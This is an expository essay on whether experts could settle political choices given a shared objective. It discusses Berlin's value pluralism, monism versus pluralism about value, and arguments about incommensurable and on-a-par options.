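# Whether experts could settle collective choices if a society shared one objective

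## The claim that agreed ends leave only technical questions

People who disagree about what their government should do may want different things, or they may want the same thing and disagree about how to get it. Evidence and calculation can help a good deal with the second kind of disagreement, but it is less clear what they can do about the first, and political philosophers have long argued about how much of politics experts could take over. The best-known modern statement of the issue comes from Isaiah Berlin (1909–97), a British philosopher and historian of ideas. In 1958 he gave "Two Concepts of Liberty", his inaugural lecture as Oxford's professor of Social and Political Theory. It remains among the most widely discussed texts in political thought, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*.

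Most of the lecture compares freedom from interference with freedom as self-government. Its first paragraph makes a broader claim, about what politics is. If people never disagreed about the ends of life, argues Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his chair would have nothing to study. He then considers an objection. Even a society of "saintly anarchists", people who have no conflicts about ultimate purpose, might still face constitutional and legislative problems, and those look political. Berlin thinks that this is simply a mistake: "Where ends are agreed, the only questions left are those of means". Such questions are technical, and experts or machines could settle them in the way that engineers or doctors settle arguments. He offers the comparison with engineers and doctors and no further argument. (Whether the anarchists would still need somebody with the right to fix common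 rules is a question about authority more than about ends.)

### The terms of the claim

An *end* is something that people value for its own sake and not only for what it brings about. A *means* is whatever brings an end about. A *shared objective* is one end that every member of a group wants realised, in the same sense and for the group as a whole. Two bidders for the same house are rivals and do not share an objective, because each wants the house for himself. People who all favour "fairness" may not share one either, because they may mean different things by the word.

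A *technical question* asks which means best serve a given end, and evidence and calculation can answer it. An *expert* is someone whose judgements on a subject are more reliable than most people's. *Authority* is a right to decide for others, who then have a duty to comply. People often have one of expertise and authority without the other. A doctor usually knows more than her adult patient about the treatment but cannot order him to take it. A football referee's decision binds the players even when he saw less than they did.

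In these terms, Berlin's claim is that if a society has a shared objective, every question it still faces is technical. Someone can accept this conditional and still deny that any society has such an objective, as Berlin does.

### Why Berlin thinks the condition never holds

The denial comes in the lecture's last section, "The One and the Many", where Berlin argues against what he calls monism. He uses the word loosely for any faith in a single criterion, including the belief that all true values fit together in one harmonious whole. Later philosophers mostly use it more narrowly. *Value monism* is the view that one thing is good in itself and explains the value of everything else. *Value pluralism* is the view that several things are good in themselves and none reduces to another, and it is usually associated with Berlin.

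Berlin holds that people have many ends and cannot realise all of them together. More equality may mean less liberty. The gain may well justify the loss, but he insists that people who give up liberty for equality have still lost some liberty and have not gained a different kind of it. He illustrates the point with two British laws that hardly anybody disputes, compulsory schooling and the ban on public executions. Both restrict freedom, and people defend them by judging that ignorance and cruel pleasures are worse than the restraint. This judgement depends on a view of what a fulfilled human life is, so it does not become a technical one when most people agree with it.

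Experts could still settle a conflict between ends if they knew how much of one was worth giving up for the other. An engineer cannot build a bridge that is both the lightest and the strongest possible, but if her client tells her how much strength is worth a tonne of steel, she can calculate the best compromise. So Berlin must also claim that options serving different values cannot be ranked on a common scale. He makes this claim near the end of the lecture, where he says that to suppose all values fit on one scale is to treat moral decision as "an operation which a slide rule could, in principle, perform". (A slide rule is a hand-held instrument that engineers used for multiplication before electronic calculators.) He thinks this picture contradicts our knowledge that people are free agents.

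Berlin calls the belief in a single harmonising formula "demonstrably false", but his evidence is the ordinary experience of choosing between ends that seem equally ultimate. That experience is fairly good evidence that values have conflicted so far. It is weaker evidence that they must conflict, which Berlin also claims when he calls it a necessary truth that we cannot have everything. Monists have replies to the evidence from experience, but the lecture does not go through them.

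Berlin's pluralism also makes the opening condition, that people agree on ends, harder to meet than it looks. Suppose everyone in a society accepted the same list of ends, including liberty and equality. They would still have to decide how much liberty to give up for how much equality. Two people could disagree about that, and even one person could be torn. If Berlin is right about values, agreement on ends leaves only technical questions when there is a single end, or when people also agree on how to weigh their different ends. This is why this report defines a shared objective as one end.

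Berlin had a political motive for pressing the point. People who are certain that a final harmony is within reach will justify almost any sacrifice of freedom that brings it closer, and he thought such certainty had allowed some of history's worst persecutors to act with a clear conscience. This is a reason to be careful with monism, but it is not evidence that monism is false, since a true belief can also have terrible effects.

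### The parallel argument about questions

Berlin (1961), in *La théorie politique existe-t-elle?*, published in English the following year, reached a similar conclusion by looking at kinds of questions instead of kinds of ends. He distinguished questions by whether people know how to answer them. Observation answers questions of fact, such as how long a drive takes. Deduction from accepted rules answers formal questions, such as what the cube root of 729 is. For philosophical questions, such as what the purpose of human life is, people have neither an answer nor an accepted method for finding one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this division from a companion essay of 1962, and the philosopher Bernard Williams finds it in both essays in his introduction to the collection in which Berlin reprinted them.

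Berlin concluded in *Does Political Theory Still Exist?* that political theory cannot give final answers to questions about justice, freedom or sovereignty, because they involve judgements of value. On his account, anyone who wants to make political theory an applied science has to let one model of human life dominate the others. As in the lecture, politics becomes technical only where the rivalry between such models has already ended.

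But the lecture and the essay set slightly different conditions. The lecture's condition is agreement about ends, while the essay's is an accepted method. A society could have an agreed end but no accepted method for reaching it. Everyone in two neighbouring countries might want lasting peace, for instance, but have no accepted way of telling which treaty would bring it. Berlin's sentence about experts and machines does not address this possibility. Williams raises a related doubt about the scientific side of the division. Berlin's view that science gives determinate answers owes something to positivism, which took natural science as the model of all knowledge. Many philosophers of science now think that natural science also relies on shifting models and presuppositions. If so, even questions that look purely technical may have less determinate answers than the comparison with engineers suggests.

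### The idea before Berlin

The idea that measurement ends disagreements goes back at least to Plato. In the *Euthyphro* (7b–d), Socrates says that people who disagree about a number settle it by calculating, and people who disagree about size or weight settle it by measuring or weighing. He says they become enemies over what is just or unjust, fine or shameful, and good or bad, where they have no comparable way to settle a disagreement.

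The *Protagoras* (356–357) describes what such scales would be. If living well consists in having as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, then people choose badly only because they misjudge amounts, much as near objects look larger than distant ones. An art of measuring pleasure and pain would correct the error. It can do so because Socrates has assumed, for the sake of argument, that pleasure is the only good. Readers of Plato still disagree about whether he believed it.

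Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, believed that agreed ends leave only technical questions. In 1789 he set out what to measure: a pleasure's intensity, duration, certainty and nearness, whether more pleasure or pain will follow from it, and how many people it reaches. Legislators were to add up the pleasures, subtract the pains and choose the law with the best balance. Berlin (1975), in *Politics*, a television interview, described the utilitarian reason for obeying a government as "a kind of technological answer". On this view, people want happiness, and obedience is the best arrangement anyone has thought of for producing it. In the same interview he also counted Plato's philosopher-rulers as experts, but of a more ambitious sort, who know what society is *for* as well as how to run it. Plato's case for expert rule therefore does not depend on Berlin's condition that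 people first agree on ends.

Berlin's lecture cites a more recent source, the "famous phrase" of the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon about replacing the government of persons with the administration of things. The attribution is probably wrong. *The Administration of Things*, a history of the phrase, traces it to Auguste Comte, Saint-Simon's younger collaborator, in an essay published in 1822 and again in 1824. Comte had written the essay at Saint-Simon's request, and the two men fell out over whose name should go on it, which may be why later readers confused them. Comte's wording was also slightly different, since he wrote of the *government* of things replacing that of men. A report on the municipality of Paris had already contrasted administering things with governing people in November 1789, but as two tasks that one city assembly could perform side by side. Comte added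 the idea that one should replace the other. The version that Berlin's audience would have known, which uses the word "administration" and has the state dying out, is from Friedrich Engels's *Anti-Dühring* of 1878.

Comte and Engels also meant different things by it. Comte believed that science would discover the laws by which societies develop, and that these laws would prescribe what to do at each stage so clearly that they left no room for the arbitrary will of a ruler or a people. This plan needs specialists, and Berlin (1979) later wrote that Comte called for an authoritarian elite to run a society that would be rational but neither democratic nor liberal. Engels expected conflict to end with the abolition of classes. The state would then have no class to repress, and only production would remain to be organised. On the reading in *The Administration of Things*, he assumed that workers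 could organise it themselves, and Lenin later claimed that administration would become simple enough for a cook. So two writers whom Berlin puts under one heading drew nearly opposite conclusions about experts. Even if agreement on ends did make all questions technical, that would not by itself seem to show that specialists should decide them.

### What it means for experts to settle a question

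Part of the difficulty is that the word "settle" is ambiguous. Suppose every resident of a town wants as few deaths as possible on its roads over the next ten years, and there is money to rebuild one junction. The claim that experts can settle which junction to rebuild might mean only that the question has a correct answer, whether or not anybody knows it. It might mean that traffic engineers can find the answer more reliably than other people. Or it might mean that the residents must accept what the engineers decide.

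A question can be settled in one of these senses and open in another. There may be a fact about which junction would save the most lives, but too few accident records to reveal it. The engineers may know the answer and still have no more right to impose it than a doctor has to impose a treatment. Berlin's comparison obscures the difference between knowing an answer and having the right to impose it, because he speaks of arguments *between* engineers or doctors. When two doctors agree on a diagnosis, their agreement ends their own argument but doesn't determine what the patient must do. The French sociologist Raymond Aron, writing after the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, raised this problem in objecting to the old slogan. He argued that anyone who wants to administer all objects must also control all individuals.

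Several conditions must therefore hold before a group can hand a question to experts. The conditions below apply to one question at a time, so a society without an overall shared objective might still be able to hand over some of its questions, even if Berlin's pluralism is correct. The conditions about values and options affect whether there is a correct answer, those about knowledge affect whether experts can find it, and the one about rights affects whether anyone else must accept it.

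1. The values at stake reduce to one end. This fails if the residents also care about quiet streets or the freedom to drive, and care about them for their own sake.
2. If the values do not reduce to one end, a common scale covers them. This fails if no amount of time saved on journeys counts as better than, worse than or equal to a given reduction in deaths.
3. The objective ranks the options. This fails if the town has agreed on "safer roads" and must choose between a plan that prevents more deaths and a plan that prevents more injuries.
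4. The choice of means brings in no further value judgement. This fails if the most effective measure is to track every car by camera, and some residents object to the tracking itself.
5. The experts know which means work. This fails if the engineers' forecasts turn out no better than the guesses of an attentive bus driver.
6. Where the experts disagree, there is a sound way to combine their judgements. This fails if competent engineers split between two junctions and the winner depends on which voting rule they happen to use.
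7. Knowing better gives the experts a right to decide. This fails if the engineers are correct about the junction and the residents, who have never agreed to be bound by them, do nothing wrong in choosing a different one.

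## Asking whether all values reduce to one end

Value monists believe, roughly, that all other goods are worth having only because they lead to one further good. If they are right, quiet streets, the freedom to drive and fewer road deaths matter only because they lead to that good. The town that wants safer roads would then need only to estimate how much of it each junction plan would produce, and better evidence would improve the estimate. Even a conflict between liberty and equality would be a question of which choice produces more of that good.

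### What a reduction has to show

Monists and pluralists agree that many things are good as means, but disagree about what is good in itself. Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, narrows the disagreement to what is good at the most basic level. A person's life can be good for her in itself and still owe its goodness to the good things that happen in it. Monists can accept any number of goods that owe their value to their parts in this way, as long as there is only one basic good.

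A long list of good things does not refute monism, the view that all good things are good for the same reason. Heathwood borrows a distinction from the American philosopher William Frankena between *which* things are good and what *makes* them good. Suppose one woman lists knowledge, friendship, health and art, and says each is good because it develops some human capacity. Her sister gives the same list but says that knowledge is good simply because it is knowledge, friendship simply because it is friendship, and so on. The sisters would admire the same lives, but the first is a monist because she gives one explanation, and her sister is a pluralist because she gives four.

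To reduce all values to one end, then, a monist has to show that one feature makes every good thing good. By this test, hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good, is monist even if the pleasure of eating and the pleasure of finishing a logic proof are different kinds of thing. Hedonists give the same reason for valuing both, and the fact that one involves food does not explain why it is good. A view that values both pleasure and knowledge remains pluralist even if someone groups them into a single kind, "pleasure or knowledge", and calls that the only good. On such a view, a morning's reading is good because the reader gained knowledge, and adding "or pleasure" explains nothing more.

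"Well-being" sounds like one thing, but people may use it for pleasure, health, a sense of achievement and more. A theory on which well-being is the only value may then be monist in name only, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) points out, and similar doubts arise about "friendship" and even "pleasure". If the members of a council all vote to maximise "community well-being", but the term is only a name for health, income, safety and green space together, they still have no shared objective, and more research into well-being will not give them one.

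Monists also face a trade-off, which the encyclopedia takes partly from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Naming a simpler good makes it harder for them to account for how complicated real choices feel, but adding complexity to that good brings them closer to pluralism.

What is good *for* a person, which philosophers call her welfare, differs from what makes an outcome good overall, so someone can be a monist about welfare and a pluralist about outcomes. Egalitarians, for instance, think the distribution of welfare matters in itself, as well as the amount. An egalitarian who thought welfare was nothing but pleasure would still have two ends for society. A government that hopes to treat all its choices as technical therefore needs monism about outcomes, not just about welfare.

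### Three candidates for the single end

The oldest candidate for a single end is pleasure, together with the absence of pain. Hedonists such as Bentham value liberty, knowledge and friendship for the enjoyment they bring and the misery they prevent, so they would see no value in a friendship that never did either. John Stuart Mill, Bentham's follower, complicated this view by arguing that the pleasures of the intellect are worth more than those of the body, and philosophers disagree about whether this made him a pluralist. Heathwood would probably still count him as a monist, since on Mill's account both sorts of pleasure are good because they are pleasures.

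Desire theorists hold instead that a person's life goes better just when she gets what she wants. Heathwood thinks this is probably the more popular view today. Welfare economists often assume it, perhaps because it seems to make welfare easier to measure. It also allows knowledge and friendship to be more than means to pleasant feelings. If a woman wants to understand the stars for its own sake, then understanding them is itself good for her. Liberty is likewise good for people who want it, but it doesn't directly benefit someone who doesn't care about it. The philosopher Peter Railton argued that a picture of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if that good could fail to engage her at all, even when she was rational and aware.

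Perfectionists hold that a life goes well when a person develops capacities that are essential to human beings, distinctive of them, or simply excellent. On this view, knowledge is good for people whether or not they want or enjoy it. A perfectionist could value friendship as the exercise of our social capacities and liberty as something people need to direct their own lives, though perfectionists might well disagree over which capacities count.

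People who hold these theories can disagree about the same policy. Suppose a contented man has never learned to read and has no wish to. A hedonist asks whether reading would make his life more enjoyable. A desire theorist asks whether he wants to read, or perhaps whether he would want to if he knew what it was like. A perfectionist is likely to say literacy would be good for him in any case. All of them are monists, so a society where everybody accepted monism could still lack a shared objective.

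### Mill's argument that rival principles need an umpire

One argument for monism does not depend on which candidate for the single end is correct. It starts from an account of expertise much like Berlin's, which Mill gives in *A System of Logic*. Mill divides practical reasoning between science and art, by which he means any practice that has rules. The art sets an end, and scientists investigate what would bring it about. Practitioners of the art then judge whether the necessary steps are within human power and, if they are, turn the findings into a rule. A scientist as such can say which means are most effective, but not whether anyone ought to pursue the end, or how far.

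Mill thinks builders and doctors are misleading models for politics, which bears directly on Berlin's comparison with engineers and doctors. Hardly anyone denies that buildings and cures are desirable, so the people who provide them seldom have to justify their ends. They have to do so only when their end competes with another, and in morals and politics this happens at every step. Even a perfect science of society would therefore not qualify its experts to say what should be done unless they also had what Mill calls a doctrine of ends.

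He then argues that any such doctrine must rest on a single principle:

1. There must be some standard for judging which ends are good and which are better than others.
2. If there were several ultimate standards, the same action might be right by one of them and wrong by another.
3. People would then need "some more general principle as umpire between them".
4. That more general principle would be the ultimate one, so there can be only one ultimate standard.

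Mill believed that the standard was the happiness of all sentient beings, though in that passage he declares this conviction without defending it. He thought happiness was the test of all other ends, but not that people should always aim at it. By that test, people may do better to cultivate a noble character, even when this reduces happiness in a particular case. This makes monism easier to reconcile with ordinary life, because people can keep deliberating about honesty, loyalty and courage while one value explains why those are worth caring about.

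Mill's argument has a flaw: people might need a standard for comparing ends even if none exists, just as two neighbours in a lawless place may badly need a judge and have none. Ultimate principles might then conflict with nothing to settle the matter. Mill rules this out in his first step by saying that there must be such a standard. Berlin would deny that step, so the argument gives him no reason to change his mind.

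The umpire would not have to be a further end, either. Mill, in *On Utilitarianism*, himself allows for an alternative. Morality needs one fundamental principle or, if there are several, "a determinate order of precedence among them". John Rawls's theory of justice has this form. It contains a principle about basic rights and a principle about the distribution of social benefits, and rights always come first. An official who followed it would have a verdict whenever the two conflicted, without believing that rights and fair shares are both forms of some third thing. (Many people find such strict priority implausible, because it forbids even a small infringement of a right for the sake of a very large gain. But that is an objection to this particular order.)

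The British philosopher Bernard Williams went further and called it "utterly baseless" to assume that people can weigh two considerations rationally only by finding a third that covers both. He thought people weigh a building's beauty against its cost without treating beauty as a kind of saving. Whether such weighing is more than guesswork depends on whether the values share a common scale, even if they share no single end. Mill's argument seems to show that anyone who wants experts to settle political questions must give them a rule for cases where ends conflict, but it doesn't show that the rule must be a single end.

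### Whether a plural list needs an explanation

Monists also argue that pluralists need to explain why their lists include some values and not others. The philosopher James Griffin listed the things that make a life go well as roughly accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. He left out virtue and self-respect, though other pluralists include one or both. If he has no reason for leaving them out, his theory leaves unexplained something that seems to need explaining. If he has a reason, it is presumably that the five share a feature the others lack. But then that feature is what makes the five good, and the theory has become a form of monism.

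A pluralist can reply that the demand assumes what it is meant to prove. If there are several basic goods, then nothing deeper explains why they are good, and a theory is not at fault for leaving out an explanation that doesn't exist. Monists will answer that, other things being equal, a theory that leaves less unexplained is more likely to be true. The pluralist might accept this but say that other things are not equal, because pluralism fits our judgements about particular cases better. Heathwood points out that a pluralist who replies this way concedes that leaving the list unexplained counts against pluralism, even if not decisively.

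A better reply is to ask the monist the same question. Why is pleasure the only good? A hedonist seems to need a reason for leaving out knowledge just as much as a pluralist needs one for leaving out self-respect, and it is not clear that hers will be any easier to find. If the question is fair, neither side can answer it, and Heathwood concludes that the argument for monism then fails. Monists may still think their view is slightly better, since it leaves one good unexplained and Griffin's leaves five. Patricia Marino disputes even this, arguing that an explanation is not better just because it has fewer principles. If there are several values, the true explanation is the one that mentions several.

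A pluralist's list of values also need not be arbitrary. W. D. Ross, the Scottish philosopher whose books of the 1930s remain the standard statement of moral pluralism, removed items when he thought he could account for them in other terms. He left aesthetic enjoyment off his list of basic goods because he thought it was a blend of pleasure and insight, both of which he had already counted. He also reduced what looked like seven duties to five by folding justice and self-improvement into the duty to produce as much good as possible. His critic H. W. B. Joseph complained that our obligations are not just a heap. Ross replied, in a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architecture". His list still has no single principle behind it, but he had a test for what to leave out.

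### Two universes and an experience machine

Ross used "the facts" to mean the considered moral convictions of thoughtful people, which he regarded as the data of ethics, much as observations are the data of a natural science. He argued for pluralism by appealing to these convictions in two thought experiments. In the first, two universes contain equal amounts of pleasure, but everyone in one is virtuous and everyone in the other is vicious. If the virtuous universe is better, something other than pleasure must make it better. In the second, two universes contain equal amounts of virtue, but one is full of intense pleasure and the other is full of intense pain. If the happy universe is better, then virtue is not the only good either. Ross arrived at four basic goods through reasoning of this kind: virtue, pleasure, knowledge, and the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous.

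Ross was arguing against the view that pleasure is the only good, but his method can be used to test any proposed single good. Someone can hold that good fixed and ask whether anything else would still make a difference. A desire theorist can imagine two universes in which people get what they want equally often. In one they mostly want to help each other, and in the other they mostly want to watch strangers suffer. A perfectionist can imagine two universes in which people develop their capacities to the same degree but are in constant pain in one of them.

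Most people probably share Ross's reactions, so monists have to explain those reactions away. One explanation is that people mistake reliable means for ends. Virtue usually does make others happier, and after a lifetime of noticing this we may go on preferring the virtuous universe even when we are told it contains no extra pleasure. Another is that our ancestors may have benefited from believing that certain things were good in themselves, whether or not they were. Ross himself accepted that a conviction's history could discredit it. He wrote that some of our strongest feelings of repulsion might turn out to be relics of forgotten totems and fetishes.

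These explanations might be true, but it is difficult to use them against pluralism alone. Creatures that did not think pain was bad would also have been less likely to survive. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that knowledge is good, it may also discredit the belief that pleasure is good, which would leave the hedonist with no value to defend. Heathwood similarly warns that arguments of this kind risk undermining every intuition about value. Some monists, such as Bentham and Mill, wanted to reform common-sense morality, and a reformer need not be troubled if his theory conflicts with it. But he then needs other evidence for the theory, and the arguments from the umpire and from explanation provide little.

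The best-known case against hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974. The machine would give a person convincing and pleasant illusions for the rest of her life, for instance that she was writing a great novel or spending time with close friends. Some people judge that this life would be worse for her than an ordinary one, though it would contain more pleasure. If they are right, pleasure is not the only thing that is good for people, which may seem to show that pluralism about welfare is true.

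That conclusion goes too far, because a desire theorist can agree that life on the machine is worse. People usually want to *have* friends and to *write* novels, and on the machine they only seem to. They get less of what they want, and that one fact explains why their lives go worse. Nozick's example is therefore evidence against hedonism, but a monist who gives up hedonism can accept it. Some philosophers argue that pluralists still give the better explanation overall.

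Falling back on desire also creates a problem, because people sometimes want things that are bad for them, or want something only because they are mistaken about it. It is hard to believe that getting these things makes their lives better. Most desire theorists therefore count only the desires that people would have if they were informed or rational, but they then need a way to determine which desires qualify. If informed people want knowledge because they see that it is worth having, its worth seems to explain their desire, and knowledge is again a good in its own right. Griffin, who defended an informed-desire theory, saw the danger that such theories "get plausible only by, in effect, ceasing to be desire accounts". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether his own theory was monist or pluralist.

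A planner who claims only to give people what they want would face the same difficulty. If she counts the desires people actually have, she may learn a good deal from surveys and prices, but she will count mistaken desires too. To correct for these, she may need her own view of what is worth wanting.

### Regret for the option not chosen

Pluralists have also argued from the way people feel after choosing well. The American philosopher Michael Stocker gave the example of a choice between lying on a beach and discussing philosophy. Suppose the beach would be very pleasant and the discussion would bring only a modest gain in understanding, so the beach makes for a better day. A person might go to the beach, believe she chose correctly, and still reasonably regret missing the conversation. By contrast, a person who correctly chooses a large milkshake over a medium one would have no reason to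 regret the medium one, because the large one contains everything the medium one had to offer.

Stocker explains the regret by saying that the beach and the conversation are good in different ways. If they differed only in how much of one good they provided, the better option would contain everything good in the worse one, as with the milkshakes, and there would be nothing to regret. Since the regret is reasonable, there must be more than one value. Berlin relies on a similar thought when he says that liberty traded for equality is still lost.

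The philosopher Thomas Hurka, himself a pluralist, thinks that this argument fails because regret makes sense whenever the lesser good is a different instance of goodness from the greater one, even if both are of the same kind. In his main example, someone can give five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another. If she gives the ten, she can still regret that the first person got nothing, even if she thinks pleasure is the only good, because his five units are not part of the ten. Hooker (1996), who thought that Hurka had settled the matter, says that regret seems silly in the milkshake sort of case because the greater good contains the lesser one. Hurka (1996) extends the point to pleasures at different times, and to pleasures that feel different, such as those of eating bagels and discussing philosophy. Theories that allow for regret in these cases can still be monist on his definition,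 because they give "a single, uniform explanation of the goodness of all good things".

Stocker (1996) replied that Hurka had relied on pluralism without acknowledging it. He imagines a father who has to give most of his free time to a sick son and regrets that the boy's brother gets so little. It matters to the father *which* child benefits, and for Stocker this means that the good of each child counts as a separate value. If only the total mattered, the father would have no more to regret than someone who sees a film at one cinema when he could have had exactly the same pleasure at another. Stocker adds that a theorist can make any theory look monist by listing a single good and hiding the other values in the rule that leads from that good to the right action. The rule might, for instance, give extra weight to benefits for one's own children.

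Hurka answers that we should count a theory's values by what it treats as good, and that Stocker begs the question when he counts any theory that allows regret as pluralist. Hurka seems to have the stronger argument about the beach example. A hedonist can say that the sunbather missed a real pleasure, quite unlike the one she got, and that nothing in her afternoon replaced it. So Berlin's observation about lost liberty is true, but it does not show that liberty and equality are different basic values. A hedonist can agree that people who lose a freedom have lost something that other people's gains do not give back to them.

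The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a limit to this defence. A hedonist may feel sorry for the man who got nothing, but by her own theory nothing of *moral* importance is missing, since the world contains more pleasure than it otherwise would have. If Stocker means regret as a sense of moral loss, Hurka has explained a different feeling. Other monists deny that the regret is reasonable. They suggest that we are only sorry we could not have both options, and confuse this with regret about our choice. But we cannot have both milkshakes either, and we do not make the same confusion there.

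For a government, distribution is probably the most important issue in this exchange. Suppose two road schemes would save the same number of lives, but one would save them in the district where most of the town's accidents already happen. Someone who thinks this counts in that scheme's favour, apart from any further effects, cares about more than the total number of lives saved. Stocker would say she treats each person's good as a separate value. Hurka suggests she may simply value equality as a second good. They disagree about how many values she has, but on either account she has more than one.

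### What the dispute decides

If monism about outcomes is true, then when people disagree about how much liberty to give up for equality, at least one of them has misjudged how much of the one good each policy would produce, or is wrong about what that good is. Evidence and calculation can help with the first kind of mistake. They help much less when a hedonist and a perfectionist disagree about what the good is, and none of the arguments above seems strong enough to settle that dispute. On a desire theory, however, a resident who wants quiet and another who wants to drive can both be right about what is good for them. A desire theorist who thinks that only the total of satisfied desire matters will say that they go wrong when either claims that the town as a whole would do better his way.

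Even if monism is true and all values reduce to one end, a society might not share an objective. Everyone in a town could be a hedonist who wants pleasure mainly for himself, and their aims could conflict like those of two bidders who want the same house. Or most people could reject monism even though it is true. Experts who knew the one good would then know what the town should pursue, but the residents would not have agreed to pursue it.

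If pluralism is true, two people can weigh liberty and equality differently without either having overlooked a fact. The philosopher John Kekes thought that accepting this could improve moral argument, because people would stop assuming that anyone who disagreed with them must be wicked. Pluralists can still think some opinions about value are mistaken, because pluralism is a claim about how many basic values there are, and there could be objective truths about all of them. For example, a pluralist can say that a council would be wrong to give no weight to road deaths.

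She can also say that many choices between different values are easy. If a plan would prevent ten deaths a year and make one street slightly noisier, the town should adopt it, and people can judge this without showing that quiet and survival are the same kind of good. A plan that prevented one death in ten years but kept half the town awake would be harder to judge. Traffic engineers could estimate the deaths and measure the noise, but they could not calculate whether the plan was worth adopting without a common scale for both.

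## Asking whether different values can be put on one scale

A *common scale* is a single measure on which people can rank options that serve different values. The town with the noisy road plan would have one if its residents could say how many quiet nights were worth one life. A pluralist can accept that such a scale exists.

### Scales without a single value

James Griffin held this kind of view about the things that make a life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his argument that we can have a "super-scale" without a "super-value", because we rank the options first and derive the quantities from the ranking. Suppose a woman judges that finishing her novel would be worth more to her life than a year of travel, and that the travel would be worth more than a new kitchen. We could score these options 3, 2 and 1, but 100, 7 and 1 would record the same ranking. The numbers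 summarise her judgements but don't explain them. A hedonist's units of pleasure are supposed to explain why one option is better than another, and reducing many values to one requires that sort of explanation. So even if all of a person's choices fit a numerical scale, she may still care about many things for their own sake.

The encyclopedia raises the worry that "worth to one's life" is really a single value under another name. The same worry applies to Michael Stocker, who thought that we compare a beach with a philosophy discussion by asking which would make for a better day, and to Ruth Chang, who thinks that every comparison needs some such "covering value". Both deny that this makes them monists. It is then unclear what determines how much each ingredient of a covering value counts. People could stipulate the proportions, as they do for the gin and vermouth in a martini, but that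 would give nobody a reason to think the proportions are right.

Many public decisions require more than a ranking. To decide whether a better treatment justifies its higher price, an official has to know how much better it is. But people can rank two options without knowing this, as when someone is sure that oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal but has no idea how much better. Monism, the view that there is only one basic value, would not guarantee a scale for measuring such differences. Chang points out that if pleasures differ in quality as well as in amount, as Mill thought, then some pleasures might be impossible to compare.

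### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that some options do not fit on a scale is from Joseph Raz, an Israeli philosopher of law. He imagined a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but Raz argued that they are not equally good either. If they were, a slight improvement to the legal career, such as a little more pay, would make it better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to.

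The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the general form of this argument, which Chang named the small-improvement argument:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

Economists had a version of this argument, about preferences, before philosophers made it about value. R. Duncan Luce published the economists' version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

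Two options are *incomparable*, in Raz's usage, when neither is better and they are not equally good. Many philosophers say "incommensurable" instead, but that word now covers what Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The argument depends on judgements like those in steps 1 and 3, not on feelings of regret, which can be reasonable even when one option is clearly better. Philosophers disagree about what those judgements show.

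These cases might show only that we are ignorant. Perhaps one career really is better, and we know too little about them to tell which. That would support leaving hard choices to experts, since a well-informed adviser might find the answer. This explanation is hard to rule out, but a person who had spent ten years in each career might know a great deal about both and still not think that a small pay rise settled the matter. Raz, Chang and John Broome all offer explanations on which the difficulty would remain even if we knew all the ordinary facts.

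### Incomparability, parity and vagueness

Raz thinks the two careers cannot be compared. There are good reasons for each, and once a person has considered them she simply chooses. Neither option is worse than the other, so she does not act against reason whichever she picks. He also thinks that some relationships depend on refusing certain comparisons. Most people would be indignant if somebody offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. On Raz's view, they believe that companionship and money cannot be compared, and they need not think companionship is worth more to be indignant. He holds that a person who does not believe the two are incomparable is not capable of real companionship. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

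It may be acceptable for a person to pick a career, or a banana over a pear, without a further reason. It seems less acceptable for a council to close a clinic and keep a library open without one, because we expect public decisions to have a justification that others can examine. That expectation is an objection to choosing without a further reason, but it does not give the council one.

Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but thinks that Raz draws too strong a conclusion from it. In *The Possibility of Parity*, she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems to have been, and their work is so different that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. She proposes that they stand in a fourth relation, *parity*, alongside better, worse and equally good. To argue that they can be compared, she imagines a chain of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo and ending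 with somebody hopeless, in which each is slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is comparable with the hopeless sculptor, since he was clearly more creative. Chang claims that a small difference in creativity cannot make two comparable artists incomparable. Applying this at each step back up the chain, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

Critics say this resembles the paradox of the heap. One grain of sand never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, yet enough grains do. If small steps can mislead us about heaps, perhaps they can mislead us about sculptors too. Derek Parfit's idea was similar to Chang's, but he called options "imprecisely" equal and thought we would still find them so if we knew all the facts. Wlodek Rabinowicz explains more clearly what parity might be. On his account, X is better than Y when everyone is rationally required to prefer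 X, and the two are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either.

Broome, a British philosopher who trained as an economist, thinks the puzzle comes from vagueness. Some men are clearly bald, some clearly are not, and for others it is neither true nor false that they are bald, even if we count their hairs. "Better than" may be vague in the same way. If so, it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better than the musical one, and the claim in step 1 of the argument that neither is better is not true.

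Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Suppose we compare a series of legal careers, from dismal to dazzling, with the same musical career. If Raz is right, there is a stretch in the middle where it is false that the legal career is better and also false that the musical one is. That stretch surely has no sharp upper edge, so just above it there should be legal careers for which it is false that the musical career is better, but neither true nor false that the legal one is. Broome thinks this is impossible because of his "collapsing principle", which implies that if it is false that the musical career is better and *not* false that the legal one is, then the legal one is better. The edge would therefore have to be sharp, which is hard to believe, so he concludes that there is no such stretch. The argument depends on this principle, and several philosophers have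 produced counterexamples to it. A simpler point in Broome's favour is that everyone already accepts that words are vague, so if vagueness can explain the hard cases, we have less reason to add a new relation.

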